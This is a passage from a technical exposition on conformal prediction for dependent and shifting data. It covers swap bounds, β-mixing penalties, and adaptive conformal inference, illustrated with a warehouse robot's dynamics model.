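The theorem gives no useful bound for a single run of a robot, even though the robot's policy, like the algorithm in the protein example, chooses each action based on what has already happened. The algorithm can choose any experiment at any time, but a robot's next step has to start where the last one ended. If the data points are the successive transitions of one run, the end state of each must equal the start state of the next, so only the true order is physically possible. Such data strictly lack the kind of density that the theorem assumes, but the formula still has a clear limit. The new transition is certain to be the last one, so its share is 100% and the radius is infinite. A useful bound from one long run needs a different kind of assumption, such as that steps far apart in time are nearly independent.

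## Proofs for correlated and slowly drifting data: coverage minus a penalty

The ordinary conformal procedure still gives a guarantee on data that are not exchangeable if the user can prove how far coverage may fall below 1 − α. The proofs bound this shortfall with a penalty that grows with how fast the system drifts or how long its steps stay correlated. The radius is easy to compute from one long run, but the penalty is much harder to work out.

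### Trading places

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, measure the departure from exchangeability by letting two data points trade places. Let Z be the whole list, with the n calibration points followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same list after point i and the new point have swapped positions. If the data are exchangeable, the two lists have the same distribution. Otherwise the total variation distance between them, written d(Z, Zⁱ), measures how far apart they are. For the ordinary recipe, the theorem is

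coverage ≥ 1 − α − [d(Z, Z¹) + … + d(Z, Zⁿ)] / (n + 1)

The proof follows the rank argument closely. A miss occurs exactly when the last score in the list lies above the 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. Swapping the last point with point i leaves the set of scores unchanged, and so the quantile too. Score i is last after the swap, so the probability that it lies above the quantile differs from the miss probability by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). At most a fraction α of any list lies above its own 1 − α quantile, so averaging over all n + 1 positions shows that the miss probability is at most α plus the average distance.

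### Recency weights for slow drift

The theorem also lets the user give each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed before seeing the data. The new point has weight 1. The shares and the radius are then computed as in the covariate-shift method. The penalty becomes the sum of the distances d(Z, Zⁱ), each multiplied by the share of point i.

These weights limit how much old data can distort the radius. They do not correct for a shift, and they need no likelihood ratio. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), for example, suggests larger weights for recent observations in a time series. If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not reduce coverage.

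Suppose the warehouse robot's tyres wear, so that the distribution of its prediction errors moves by 0.0001 in total variation at each step, and that the steps are independent. Swapping two independent points changes the distribution of the whole sequence by at most twice the distance between the two points' distributions, so a point that is k steps old adds at most 0.0002k, times its weight, to the penalty. With 1,000 equally weighted points, the penalty is 0.1, and guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%. If the weights instead shrink by 1% with each step back in time, and the record is long, the penalty is 0.0002 × 99, or about 0.02.

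A high coverage target makes this trade much worse. The weights in the example add up to 99, so the new point puts 1% of the total weight at infinity, and any target above 99% gives an infinite radius. A target of 99.9% needs weights that add up to at least 999, so they can shrink by at most 0.1% per step. The penalty is then 0.2. The user also has to assume the drift rate, because only future data would reveal it.

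### Why the same bound fails under short-range correlation

Suppose instead that the robot's tyres are perfect and the floor alternates between smooth and rough, changing with probability 1/500 at each step. Over 100,000 steps the robot crosses about 200 stretches of floor, so the calibration scores contain a fair sample of both kinds and the ordinary conformal method should work well.

The swap bound is nevertheless too weak to be useful here. A calibration step from the distant past has a different floor from the new step half the time. Swapping the two then puts a single rough step in the middle of a smooth stretch, or the reverse. Such an isolated step almost never occurs in the original sequence, so the distance d(Z, Zⁱ) is close to 0.5 for most points, and the guarantee drops from 90% to about 40%. Recency weights would not fix this, since a radius based mostly on recent steps would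 fit the current floor and be wrong after the next change.

The distance is large because the swap separates both points from their neighbours, even though the ordinary conformal procedure does not depend on the order of the scores. A better proof has to keep neighbouring points together.

### β-mixing: how long a system remembers

Such a proof needs a measure of how quickly dependence on the past fades. For a stationary sequence, meaning one whose joint distribution is the same whenever the observation starts, the β-mixing coefficient β(τ) provides this measure. It compares two joint distributions of the sequence up to time k and the sequence after a gap of τ steps. The first is the actual joint distribution, and the second draws the later part from an independent copy of the sequence. The coefficient is the total variation distance between them, maximised over k. It is 0 if the future after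 the gap is independent of the past and close to 1 if the past largely determines it. A sequence is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to zero as the gap grows.

For the robot on two kinds of floor, the floor's coefficient is β(τ) = ½ × 0.996^(τ+1), which is the amount by which the chance of being on the same floor after τ + 1 steps exceeds one half. After 1,500 steps it is about 0.001. If the errors depend only on the floor and on independent noise, their coefficient is no larger.

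Exponential decay of this kind is common. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, list the standard autoregressive and moving-average models, the GARCH models used for financial volatility, and every stationary Markov chain whose dependence on its starting state fades at a geometric rate. A robot under a fixed policy is a Markov chain if its state records everything that affects what happens next, so it belongs on this list if it is also stationary and its dependence on the starting state fades that fast.

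### Blocking

The traditional way to use mixing is to cut a run of n steps into 2m blocks of length a and look only at every other block. These m blocks have gaps of a steps between them, so replacing them with independent blocks changes any probability by at most about m × β(a). Ordinary results for independent data then apply to the m blocks, and the same argument covers the other half of the run. Longer blocks reduce the error from the replacement but leave fewer blocks, so the proof uses a length that balances the two effects.

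Oliveira and colleagues applied this idea to split conformal prediction. Their bound contains several terms, but for a model trained on separate data its order, up to logarithmic factors, is

loss of coverage ≈ √(τ/n) + 2β(τ)

for the best choice of τ. The blocks exist only in the proof. The engineer runs the ordinary recipe and never chooses a block length, and the model may be arbitrarily bad. Earlier results for time series had required it to approach the truth as data accumulate. The paper also bounds the fraction of covered steps in a later stretch of the same run, with a stated confidence, and the coverage within chosen groups of states, such as all fast driving. The group version needs a separate radius for each group, and its error grows in inverse proportion to how often the group occurs.

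The square root appears because the blocking argument proves more than marginal coverage requires. It shows that the calibration quantile is close to the true quantile with high probability, and with n/τ roughly independent blocks the typical error is of order √(τ/n). But marginal coverage averages over calibration sets, so errors in the two directions can cancel.

### Moving blocks instead of points

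In *Predictive inference for time series* (2025, published in 2026 at a learning theory conference), Barber and Pananjady remove the square root by using a less disruptive swap. They cut the sequence in two, drop τ points at the cut and exchange the pieces, instead of swapping two points.

Take ten points, w₁ to w₁₀, with τ = 5 and k = 3. Dropping five points in the middle leaves

(w₁, w₂, w₈, w₉, w₁₀)

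The other arrangement drops a different five and puts the late piece first:

(w₉, w₁₀, w₁, w₂, w₃)

Both lists consist of a stretch of two consecutive points followed by a stretch of three. The last entry is the new point in one list and an old point, w₃, in the other. Almost every point keeps its neighbours, and the lists differ only in how the two stretches relate to each other. The switch coefficient for k and τ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists.

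If the sequence is stationary, a stretch of three consecutive points has the same distribution wherever it occurs. Treating the two stretches in each list as independent changes that list's distribution by at most β(τ). The two lists then have the same distribution, so the switch coefficient is at most 2β(τ).

The rest of the proof resembles the earlier one. Deleting τ scores from a list of n + 1 shifts the level of its quantile by at most τ/(n + 1). The probability that the new score lies below the quantile is therefore at least the probability that score k lies below a slightly lower quantile, minus the switch coefficient. Averaging over k gives

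coverage ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)]

For the robot on two floors with 100,000 calibration steps, the best gap is about 1,500 steps and the loss is about 0.017, compared with almost 0.5 under the swap bound. When the scores are distinct, coverage also cannot exceed the nominal level by more than roughly 0.017, so correlation cannot make the method very conservative on average.

The theorem applies to the sequence of scores as well as to the sequence of states. When each score is computed from the data at its own step, the scores' switch coefficients are no larger than those of the data. A perfect dynamics model has independent scores, so it would lose no coverage however slowly the states mixed. A better model can therefore improve the coverage guarantee as well as shrink the radius.

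### How much calibration data the penalty requires

Suppose that β(τ) is at most 5 × 0.9^τ, so the bound on dependence halves about every seven steps. The table gives the loss at the best τ. The blocking-rate figures omit constants and logarithms, which would make them larger.

| Calibration steps n | Order of the blocking bound | Barber and Pananjady, model trained on separate data | Barber and Pananjady, model trained earlier in the same run (α = 0.1) |
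|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.030 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |

For α = 0.1, the loss is tolerable. The guaranteed coverage is 82.4% with 1,000 steps and 89.0% with 10,000. When the model comes from separate data, the penalty does not depend on α, so the user can compensate by raising the nominal coverage. With 1,000 steps, a nominal 97.6% gives a guaranteed 90%, but the radius is larger.

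For α = 0.001, the same 10,000 steps guarantee only 98.9% coverage, which allows eleven misses per thousand when the user asked for at most one. Changing the nominal level can't fix this, because the penalty alone exceeds the miss rate the user can accept. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 takes about 120,000 steps, and reducing it to 0.0001 takes about 1.4 million. Safety arguments often need similarly small values of α, such as the 0.002 per step for a 50-step run.

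Recording the same robot ten times as often does not help either. It yields ten times as many steps, but the dependence decays about a tenth as fast per step, so the bound hardly changes. The bound depends mainly on how long the robot has run relative to how long its data stay correlated.

### Models with memory and models trained on the same run

Many learned dynamics models use the last L observations as well as the current one, for example to infer a hidden load from recent motion. Their scores overlap in the data they use, so they are correlated even if the data are independent. The general bound for this case is

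loss ≤ min over τ of [(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ)]

A model that looks back ten steps raises the loss from 0.076 to 0.086 with 1,000 steps in the example above.

The score can be any function of L + 1 consecutive data points, so the same argument also applies to whole stretches of a run. Suppose the score is the largest error in a 50-step forecast, and we discard the last 49 calibration windows because they overlap with the future one. By the deletion step of the proof, this adds at most another L/(n − L + 1) to the loss. With 10,000 steps the total loss is about 0.02, so nominal 90% coverage becomes 88% for the whole 50-step stretch. Adding up 50 single-step penalties of 0.01 would have given a loss of about 0.5. This provides trajectory-wise coverage without resets, but only on average over the states that the robot normally visits, so it does not apply to a run from a starting point that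 the engineer chooses.

When an engineer trains the model on the beginning of a run and calibrates on the rest, the earliest calibration steps resemble the last training steps, and the errors there may be too small. Barber and Pananjady handle this by ignoring the first τ′ calibration scores in the proof:

loss ≤ min over τ, τ′ of [(τ + ατ′ + L)/(n − τ′ − L + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ′)]

Here n counts only the calibration steps. The last column of the table shows that the extra penalty is small if the dependence fades quickly.

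### The worst case that matches the bound

Barber and Pananjady also prove that, for stationary sequences in general, the penalty cannot be reduced by more than a constant factor. They construct a sequence that, with probability b/4, increases step by step through a very long list of values, and otherwise consists of independent draws. When the sequence increases, each score is almost certainly larger than all earlier ones, so the prediction set misses the new point. Overall coverage is therefore about (1 − b/4)(1 − α), while the theorem's penalty is at most b. For this sequence with α = 0.1, the penalty is at most about 4.4 times the actual loss of coverage.

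In this sequence, two consecutive values reveal which of the two cases holds for the whole run, so the dependence never fades, however long the gap. The example establishes what a bound can achieve if it uses only the size of the penalty. It does not show whether a robot whose memory fades exponentially loses nearly as much coverage as the theorem allows. However, the simulations that motivated the paper, which use moving-average noise, do show a coverage loss that grows in proportion to the length of the memory and shrinks like 1/n.

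### One run of a stable linear system

The mixing coefficient of a linear system follows from its equations. Lee and Matni study

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + wₜ

with independent Gaussian noise. The spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and the system is stable when it is below 1. Such a system need not be strictly stationary, but its distribution approaches the long-run one, and Lee and Matni need only this weaker property, asymptotic stationarity. Their coefficient β̄(k) is the average distance between the long-run distribution and the distribution of the state k steps ahead, given the past. It satisfies

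β̄(k) ≤ Γρᵏ

where Γ depends on A and on the spread of the long-run distribution. The decay rate ρ has to be slightly above ρ(A), because Γ is infinite when the two are equal. For the one-dimensional system with A = 0.9, a rate of ρ = 0.91 gives Γ ≈ 150. Under feedback control, the relevant matrix is that of the closed loop, so a drone that would fall without its controller can still mix with it.

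Lee and Matni analyse a close relative of split conformal prediction called risk-controlling prediction sets. It picks the smallest radius at which the fraction of misses in the run is at most α. Its guarantee is calibration-conditional. With confidence 1 − δ over the run, a fresh step from the long-run distribution is a miss with probability at most α plus a penalty. The proof takes every s-th step of the run, treats the m steps it collects as independent, and repeats this for each of the s possible starting points. The penalty is

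√( log( s / (δ − nβ̄(s)) ) / m )

where n = m × s is the length of the run. For a step that comes k steps after the run, the bound on its miss probability, averaged over runs, rises by a further β̄(k).

With A = 0.9 and 95% confidence, the paper's recommended choice of s gives a penalty of about 0.43 for a run of 10,000 steps, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.05 for a million. Barber and Pananjady's formula with the same constants gives a loss of about 0.015 for 10,000 steps, but it bounds marginal coverage and requires strict stationarity. An engineer can largely meet that requirement by discarding the first 200 steps, after which the distance from the long-run distribution is about one in a million. A guarantee that holds with high confidence for a single calibration set does need a larger penalty, but the difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since Lee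 and Matni suspect that the slow rate comes from their proof.

### A theorem without stationarity

Lee and Matni also prove a bound that assumes only that the present does not depend on the future, so the data need not be mixing or stationary. The user chooses weights for the past steps, as with recency weights, and lowers the permitted fraction of misses, α, by √(8 log(1/δ)) times the length of the weight vector. With equal weights, 10,000 steps and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this correction is 0.049, about half of α = 0.1. For α = 0.001, the correction is at least as large as α unless the run has more than 24 million steps.

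The theorem then bounds the probability of a miss at the next step, given everything that has happened so far, by α + D. The term D is that same probability minus the weighted average of the corresponding probabilities at past steps, each conditional on what had happened before that step. The next-step probability therefore appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves only a bound on past risk. With confidence 1 − δ, its weighted average was at most α. This result holds for dependent data, but applying it to the next step requires an assumption about how much riskier that step can be. If a robot is about to leave the smooth floor, D could be close to 1.

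The preprint suggested that D would be small for mixing data. The published version obtains only a constant that does not shrink as the run gets longer, even under a stronger form of mixing. Lee and Matni attribute this to conditioning on the past at every step. Their general theorem therefore does not reproduce their result for stable systems. The preprint also proposes estimating D from data and choosing the weights accordingly, which would require a limit on how fast the system can change, and possibly several runs.

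### Estimating the mixing coefficient

All these penalties depend on β(τ), which engineers seldom know. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) observed that researchers who rely on mixing assumptions never test them, and proposed what it called the first method for estimating the coefficients from a single run. A follow-up, *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (2011), recovered known rates in simple simulated examples.

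For a Markov chain with finitely many states, *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) estimates β(s) by taking every s-th state of the run and counting how often each state x immediately precedes each state x′. If states s steps apart were independent, the count for each pair would be close to the product of the two states' separate counts divided by the total number of pairs. The estimate is half the sum of the absolute deviations from these values, divided by the total number of pairs.

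Mixing coefficients are hard to estimate accurately. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (2024) bounds the average error of such an estimate by a term of order |X|²/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where |X| is the number of states. In the example with 1,000 calibration steps, the best gap was 66 steps and β(66) was about 0.005. By this formula, estimating β(66) to within 0.005 on a grid of ten states takes about 400 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is a worst-case figure, but ten cells is a very coarse description of a robot. Merging states into cells can also hide dependence but never create it, so an estimate from a coarse grid may be too low.

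Results for general processes are weaker. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) constructs estimators that converge to β(τ) for any stationary ergodic sequence, and *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) addresses the sum of the coefficients for a stricter form of mixing. Consistency only describes the limit of an infinitely long run, so it does not bound β(τ) after an hour of driving. In practice, the user either assumes a decay rate or derives one from a model of the system, and a guarantee that uses a derived rate is only as good as the model.

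### Systems that never mix

A linear system with Gaussian noise on every state mixes only if its spectral radius is below 1. The position of a robot that wanders without a target behaves like a random walk, whose spread grows without bound, so the robot's states have no long-run distribution. The scores may still mix if the model's errors depend on speed and not on position, and Barber and Pananjady's theorem requires only the scores to mix. This does not help when the controller is still learning, because each update changes the closed loop and the sequence is not stationary while the updates continue.

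Some stable systems also fail the definition. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, use the sequence Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁/2 + Bₜ, where each Bₜ is 0 or 1. Its correlation halves at every step, but the binary digits of Wₜ record all past values of B, so anyone who knows the present value exactly can reconstruct the past. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the coefficient β(τ) is 1 at every gap, and so are the switch coefficients, which makes the bounds of Oliveira and colleagues and of Barber and Pananjady vacuous. Gaussian noise would blur the digits and remove the problem, so the example has little practical importance for most physical systems, but it shows that β can greatly exaggerate the dependence that matters for coverage.

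Zhai and colleagues replace mixing with a measure of how much changing one past noise term, with all the others fixed, changes the probability that a later score exceeds a threshold. This measure can be worked out from the equations of many models, and it handles some sequences whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. If the effect of the change fades fast enough, the coverage error is at most a constant times 1/√n, plus a constant times the error of the fitted model. The second term is a serious drawback for learned dynamics, because the penalty never disappears if a neural network doesn't approach the true dynamics, whereas Barber and Pananjady's bound holds for any model. Zhai and colleagues also prove that the intervals approach the best possible length, which none of the mixing results above does.

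Meyer and Xu (2026) extend the mixing results in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, which is useful for robots with many state variables. Their score learns the shape of the error distribution, so the prediction set need not be a ball or an ellipsoid. They prove marginal coverage for stationary sequences under a condition weaker than β-mixing.

### After a change of policy

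The mixing bounds assume stationarity, meaning that the new step comes from the same process as the calibration steps, so they do not apply once a different policy takes over. The swap bound still applies because it holds for any data. For the earlier robot, whose behaviour policy drove fast 5% of the time and whose target policy drives fast half the time, each swap has a penalty of 0.45 if we treat the steps as independent. With 99 old steps, the guarantee then falls from 90% to about 45%. The true coverage was just below 50%, so the bound is nearly exact, but it does not restore the lost coverage.

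Recency weights reduce the penalty as data from the new policy accumulate. With weights that shrink by 1% per step, the penalty is about 0.16 after 100 steps under the new policy and 0.02 after 300. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the first steps after the switch, when the controller enters states where nobody has tested the model.

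## Proofs without assumptions on the data: adaptive conformal inference

A robot that has just switched to a new policy can observe after every step whether its last prediction set contained the true state. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) uses this feedback to enlarge the next set after a miss and shrink it after a hit. Its guarantee requires no likelihood ratio, drift rate or mixing coefficient and holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, but it concerns only long-run coverage.

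### The update

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the recipe of split conformal prediction but replace the fixed miscoverage level α with a working level α(t) that changes at every step. The radius at step t is the 1 − α(t) quantile of the available scores, often a sliding window of recent ones, so a lower level gives a larger radius. Once the true state arrives, let miss(t) be 1 if it lay outside the set and 0 otherwise. The next level is

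α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t))

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, a hit raises the level by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045. The level therefore holds steady on average only if one step in ten is a miss.

The level can drift below 0, where the method outputs the set of all possible states and cannot miss, or above 1, where it outputs the empty set and always misses.

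The method works well when the old scores include errors as large as the new ones, but in the wrong proportion. For example, the warehouse robot's old policy drove fast 5% of the time, and its new policy drives fast half the time. The largest 1% of the old scores are then the top fifth of the fast ones. A radius set at the 99% quantile misses a fifth of the fast steps, which is a tenth of all steps under the new policy. The right level for a 10% miss rate is therefore 0.01, and ACI finds it by trial and error.

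### The proof

The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. It falls only after a miss, and a miss is possible only if the level is at least 0, because below 0 the set contains everything. A miss lowers the level by γ(1 − α), which is less than γ, so the level cannot fall below −γ. Similarly, the level rises only after a hit, which requires a level of at most 1, and a hit raises it by γα, so it cannot exceed 1 + γ.

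Now add up the updates over T steps. Each step contributes γα, and each miss subtracts γ, so

α(T + 1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses)

Rearranging gives

number of misses − αT = [α(1) − α(T + 1)] / γ

The left side is the number of misses in excess of the target, and it depends only on where the level started and where it is now. Since both are confined to a short interval, the excess cannot grow with T. Gibbs and Candès state the result as

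|miss rate − α| ≤ [max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ] / (γT)

With α = α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps this is 0.181, so the bound guarantees only about 72% coverage.

This bound is the same for undercoverage and overcoverage, but the identity gives a much tighter limit on undercoverage. The level cannot fall below −0.0045, so there can be at most 0.1045/0.005 = 20.9 misses above the target number, and coverage over the first 1,000 steps is at least 87.9%. The bound is looser because it also allows for sets so wide that the level climbs from 0.1 to just above 1, which would take about 1,800 steps without a miss.

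The identity also gives the number of excess misses that a shift causes. When the robot starts to drive fast, the level has to move from 0.1 to 0.01, which takes 0.09/0.005 = 18 excess misses if the old scores dominate the window. Gibbs and Candès use a similar calculation to argue that their bound is close to tight just after the start. If a single level is right throughout, the expected number of excess misses approaches the distance between the initial level and the right one, divided by γ.

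A larger step size lowers the limit on excess misses. With γ = 0.05, the robot can have at most 2.9 excess misses, however long it runs. But at this step size, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven sets contain every possible state. The limit is lower partly because these sets, though useless, cannot miss.

### Why a controller that reacts does not break the proof

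The proof uses no probability. It only tracks a sequence of hits and misses, so it holds however that sequence was produced. The controller may use the radius to choose its action, that action may change the next state, and the policy may differ at every step. Even an adversary who chose each outcome after seeing the prediction set could not push the long-run miss rate far from α. Standard weighted conformal prediction and the mixing bounds both assume there is no such feedback from the prediction sets to the data.

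The remaining two conditions apply to the method itself. After each step, it must receive feedback on whether the set contained the true state, and it must output every possible state when the level is negative. The second condition is awkward for a robot, since no plan is safe for every possible state. If engineers cap the radius at, say, 50 cm, an error above 50 cm can produce a miss at a negative level. The level can then keep falling, and the proof fails.

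The condition is satisfied if the robot stops until the radius is finite again. However, each step of waiting counts as a hit, so the robot resumes after a fixed number of steps whether or not its model has improved.

### Runs of misses

The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. If the level is 0.1 and the next 22 sets all miss, the level falls to 0.001. The set may still be finite, so a 23rd miss can follow. That miss lowers the level to −0.0035, and the next seven sets contain everything. If the errors still exceed every score in the window, the robot then gets one finite set that misses, followed by nine infinite ones, and this cycle repeats with exactly 90% coverage. In practice the new, larger errors enter the window and the radius grows, so the cycle should not last.

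The run of misses can be longer after a period without any. Suppose the window holds scores from rough floor while the robot drives on smooth floor. After 800 steps without a miss, the level is 0.5, and when the robot returns to rough floor, the set can miss up to 112 times in a row before it becomes infinite. More typically, the radius would start as the median rough-floor error, half the steps would miss at first, and about 80 excess misses would accumulate before the level returned to 0.1.

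The method works poorly at high coverage targets. With α = α(1) = 0.001 and the same γ, a single miss lowers the level to about −0.004, and each hit afterwards raises it by only 0.000005, so the robot's prediction sets are infinite for about 800 steps. To avoid this, γ would have to be about as small as α, but then the level would respond slowly to a change.

### The objection, and stronger targets

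A method can meet a long-run coverage target without learning anything. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, credit this objection to Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. ACI may reach 90% coverage only because it corrects its past mistakes, with its level swinging between much too high and much too low so that the errors cancel. In the extreme case, a method could reach 90% by outputting infinite sets 90% of the time and empty sets the other 10%.

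Bastani and colleagues propose a target that this rule fails. Under threshold calibration, for each threshold value, coverage must be close to 1 − α over the steps on which the method used that value. The infinite sets have 100% coverage and the empty ones 0%, so neither meets this condition. Under their full requirement, multivalid coverage, the condition must also hold within each of a chosen collection of groups, such as fast driving or driving with a load.

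Coverage takes longer to reach its target when the steps are split this finely. Bastani and colleagues point out that the gap between measured and target coverage cannot shrink faster than about 1/√n over n steps, because even perfect sets miss at random. With 20 threshold values and five equally common groups, 10,000 steps leave about 100 for each combination, and chance alone then moves the measured coverage by about 3 percentage points.

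Unlike ACI, multivalid methods also require the score distributions to be smooth, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) note in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. In the formal model, the opponent sees all past thresholds and scores before choosing the distribution of the next score. A controller that chooses its action after seeing the current radius does not obviously fit that model.

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) connects this target to online learning, where regret is the loss a method could have avoided in hindsight. It relates multivalid coverage to swap regret, the loss a method could have avoided by consistently replacing one of its choices with another. It also extends ACI to give coverage within groups.

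### Tracking the radius directly

ACI chooses a quantile of old scores, so its largest finite radius is the largest score in the window. A simpler method drops the quantile and moves the radius q itself:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(t) × (miss(t) − α)

The step size η(t) is now a distance. With η = 0.5 cm and α = 0.1, a miss adds 0.45 cm to the radius and a hit removes 0.05 cm.

Suppose the robot moves from smooth floor, where errors are below 1 cm, to rough floor, where they are above 5 cm. Starting from 1 cm, the tracked radius passes 5 cm after nine misses. ACI with a window of 1,250 scores, the length Gibbs and Candès used for daily stock prices, misses 19 times before its radius includes any of the new errors. The ordinary method, with the level fixed at 0.1, misses 126 times with the same window. Tracking's advantage over ACI depends on choosing a suitable η, which requires some idea of how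 large the errors can become.

The guarantee requires scores between 0 and some maximum B. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the step sizes never increase, then

|miss rate − α| ≤ [B + η(1)] / [η(T) × T]

With a constant step, the proof is the same as for ACI, because a radius above B cannot miss and a negative radius always does. With decreasing steps, adding up the updates bounds only a weighted sum, in which each miss counts in proportion to the step size at the time. But that bound holds over every stretch of time that ends at T, and the unweighted sum is a combination of the sums over these stretches, with weights that add up to 1/η(T).

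When the data are independent and identically distributed and the score distribution converges, steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t make the probability of coverage converge to 1 − α. With a constant step on the same kind of data, the probability of coverage returns infinitely often to values near 0 and near 1. If that step is small, these extreme swings may be too rare to matter, but smaller fluctuations persist indefinitely.

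When step sizes shrink over time, the radius adapts slowly to later changes. A step size of 5 cm × t^(−0.6) falls to about 0.02 cm after 10,000 time steps, and the radius would then need over 200 misses to grow from 1 cm to 5 cm. With B = 20 cm, the bound on the gap between the long-run miss rate and its target is 12.6 percentage points for this run, compared with 0.4 points for a constant step size of 0.5 cm.

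### Tuning the step size online

Gibbs and Candès showed in 2021 that the best step size γ is proportional to the square root of how fast the right level changes, which nobody knows in advance. Their 2023 method, dynamically tuned ACI, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combines their levels, giving more weight to copies that have recently performed well. The experiments used eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128.

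To score the copies, let b be the level at which the set would only just have contained the outcome. A copy with level θ then has the loss

α(b − θ) if θ ≤ b, and (1 − α)(θ − b) if θ > b

The pinball loss penalizes misses heavily and sets that are too wide only lightly. ACI's update is a gradient step of size γ on this loss. After each step, the method shrinks each copy's weight exponentially in its loss, then spreads a small share of the total weight evenly over all copies. A copy that has performed poorly can therefore regain weight quickly when conditions change. AgACI, an earlier method of the same kind, weights the copies by their entire history and adapts more slowly.

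Gibbs and Candès bound the average loss over every window of a given length N. Up to constants, it exceeds the loss of the best moving sequence of levels by at most

√(log N / N) + √(total movement of the best level / N)

ACI's long-run bound allows bad stretches as long as good ones balance them, whereas this one limits the loss within each stretch. However, its constants make it very weak. For a window of 500 steps, the bound is at least 0.18 even if the best level never moves. With well-calibrated scores and α = 0.1, the best level has an average loss of 0.045, and always predicting the infinite set has a loss of 0.05, only 0.005 more. The bound would need a window of at least 640,000 steps to exclude this useless rule.

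The example also shows that small regret in this loss does not directly imply good coverage, a general problem that Gui and colleagues mention. Gibbs and Candès can derive coverage from regret, but only by assuming that b has a density bounded away from zero. They prove long-run coverage only when the two parameters that control the weights shrink to zero over time, which makes the method less responsive. They still recommend constant or slowly changing values, and report that the resulting bias was too small to matter in their examples.

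The method simplifies an algorithm from control theory, where actions affect later states. Gibbs and Candès dropped the part that handled this effect because their forecasts did not influence the data. But if a robot's controller uses the radius, a different level would have taken the robot to different states. The engineer therefore cannot tell from a comparison with the best level on the recorded sequence what that level would have achieved.

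### Recomputing the old scores

The scores in ACI's window are usually computed once, when each step happens. If the engineer keeps retraining the dynamics model, most of those scores come from models no longer in use. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, Jun and Ohn (2026) recompute every score in the window whenever a new data point arrives. To score each point, they fit a model to all the other points and measure its error on the one left out.

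Done naively, this means refitting the model once for every point in the window at every step. For kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted average of past outcomes, there is a shortcut:

error without point i = (ordinary error at i) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

where Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly the outcome at point i influences the model's own prediction there. The method also updates a stored matrix inverse instead of recalculating it. The cost per step falls from the order of n⁴ to n² for a window of n points. For their window of 250 points, that is from about 4 billion operations to about 60,000, ignoring constants.

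The long-run guarantee still holds, because the level is updated in the same way and the proof assumes nothing about where the scores came from. However, the paper's text assigns the empty set to negative levels and the infinite set to levels above 1, and the proof needs the reverse. If an engineer followed the text literally, a run of misses would lead to an empty set, which would cause another miss, and the level would keep falling forever.

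In simulations, the intervals were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods. The shortcut works only for models whose predictions are linear in the past outcomes, so it does not cover a neural network trained in the usual way. It would also only partly solve the problem of a policy change, because the recomputed scores describe the current model only at states the old policy visited.

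### What tight long-run control costs on well-behaved data

Since engineers seldom know whether their data will shift, they would like a method that guarantees long-run coverage on any sequence and matches split conformal prediction when the data are independent and identically distributed. Gui and colleagues determine when this is possible. They consider methods that satisfy, on every sequence and after every number of steps T,

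|miss rate − α| ≤ κ × T^(−r)

The exponent r lies between 0 and 1, and κ is a constant. The paper writes β for r, but this β is unrelated to mixing. ACI with a constant step has r = 1, the strictest case.

Gui and colleagues compare a method with an ideal predictor that knows the distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at each step given the past. They measure the expected number of steps at which only one of the two covers the outcome. They prove that the smallest achievable value of this number, in the worst case over distributions with continuous scores, is of order T^max(1/2, r).

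A loss of order √T is unavoidable even without the constraint, because the method must learn the right radius from data. Split conformal prediction achieves this order. After 10,000 steps, its coverage given the past is on average within about half a percentage point of the target. The long-run guarantee therefore doesn't increase the order of the loss when r is at most 1/2, but it determines that order when r is larger.

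The ideal predictor's misses behave like independent flips of a biased coin, so their excess over αT fluctuates by about 0.3√T for α = 0.1, which is 30 misses after 10,000 steps and 300 after a million. The constraint allows an excess of κT^(1−r). If r is below 1/2, this limit grows faster than the random fluctuations, and the ideal predictor seldom reaches it. If r = 1, the limit is constant, and any method that satisfies the constraint has to keep overriding good prediction sets.

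For r above 1/2, we can count the overrides by dividing the run into blocks of length n. We choose n just large enough that the ideal excess typically moves further within a block than the constraint allows. The excess moves by about √n, so n must be about T^(2−2r). Each block then forces at least about √n overrides, and there are T/n blocks, so the total is at least about T/√n = T^r.

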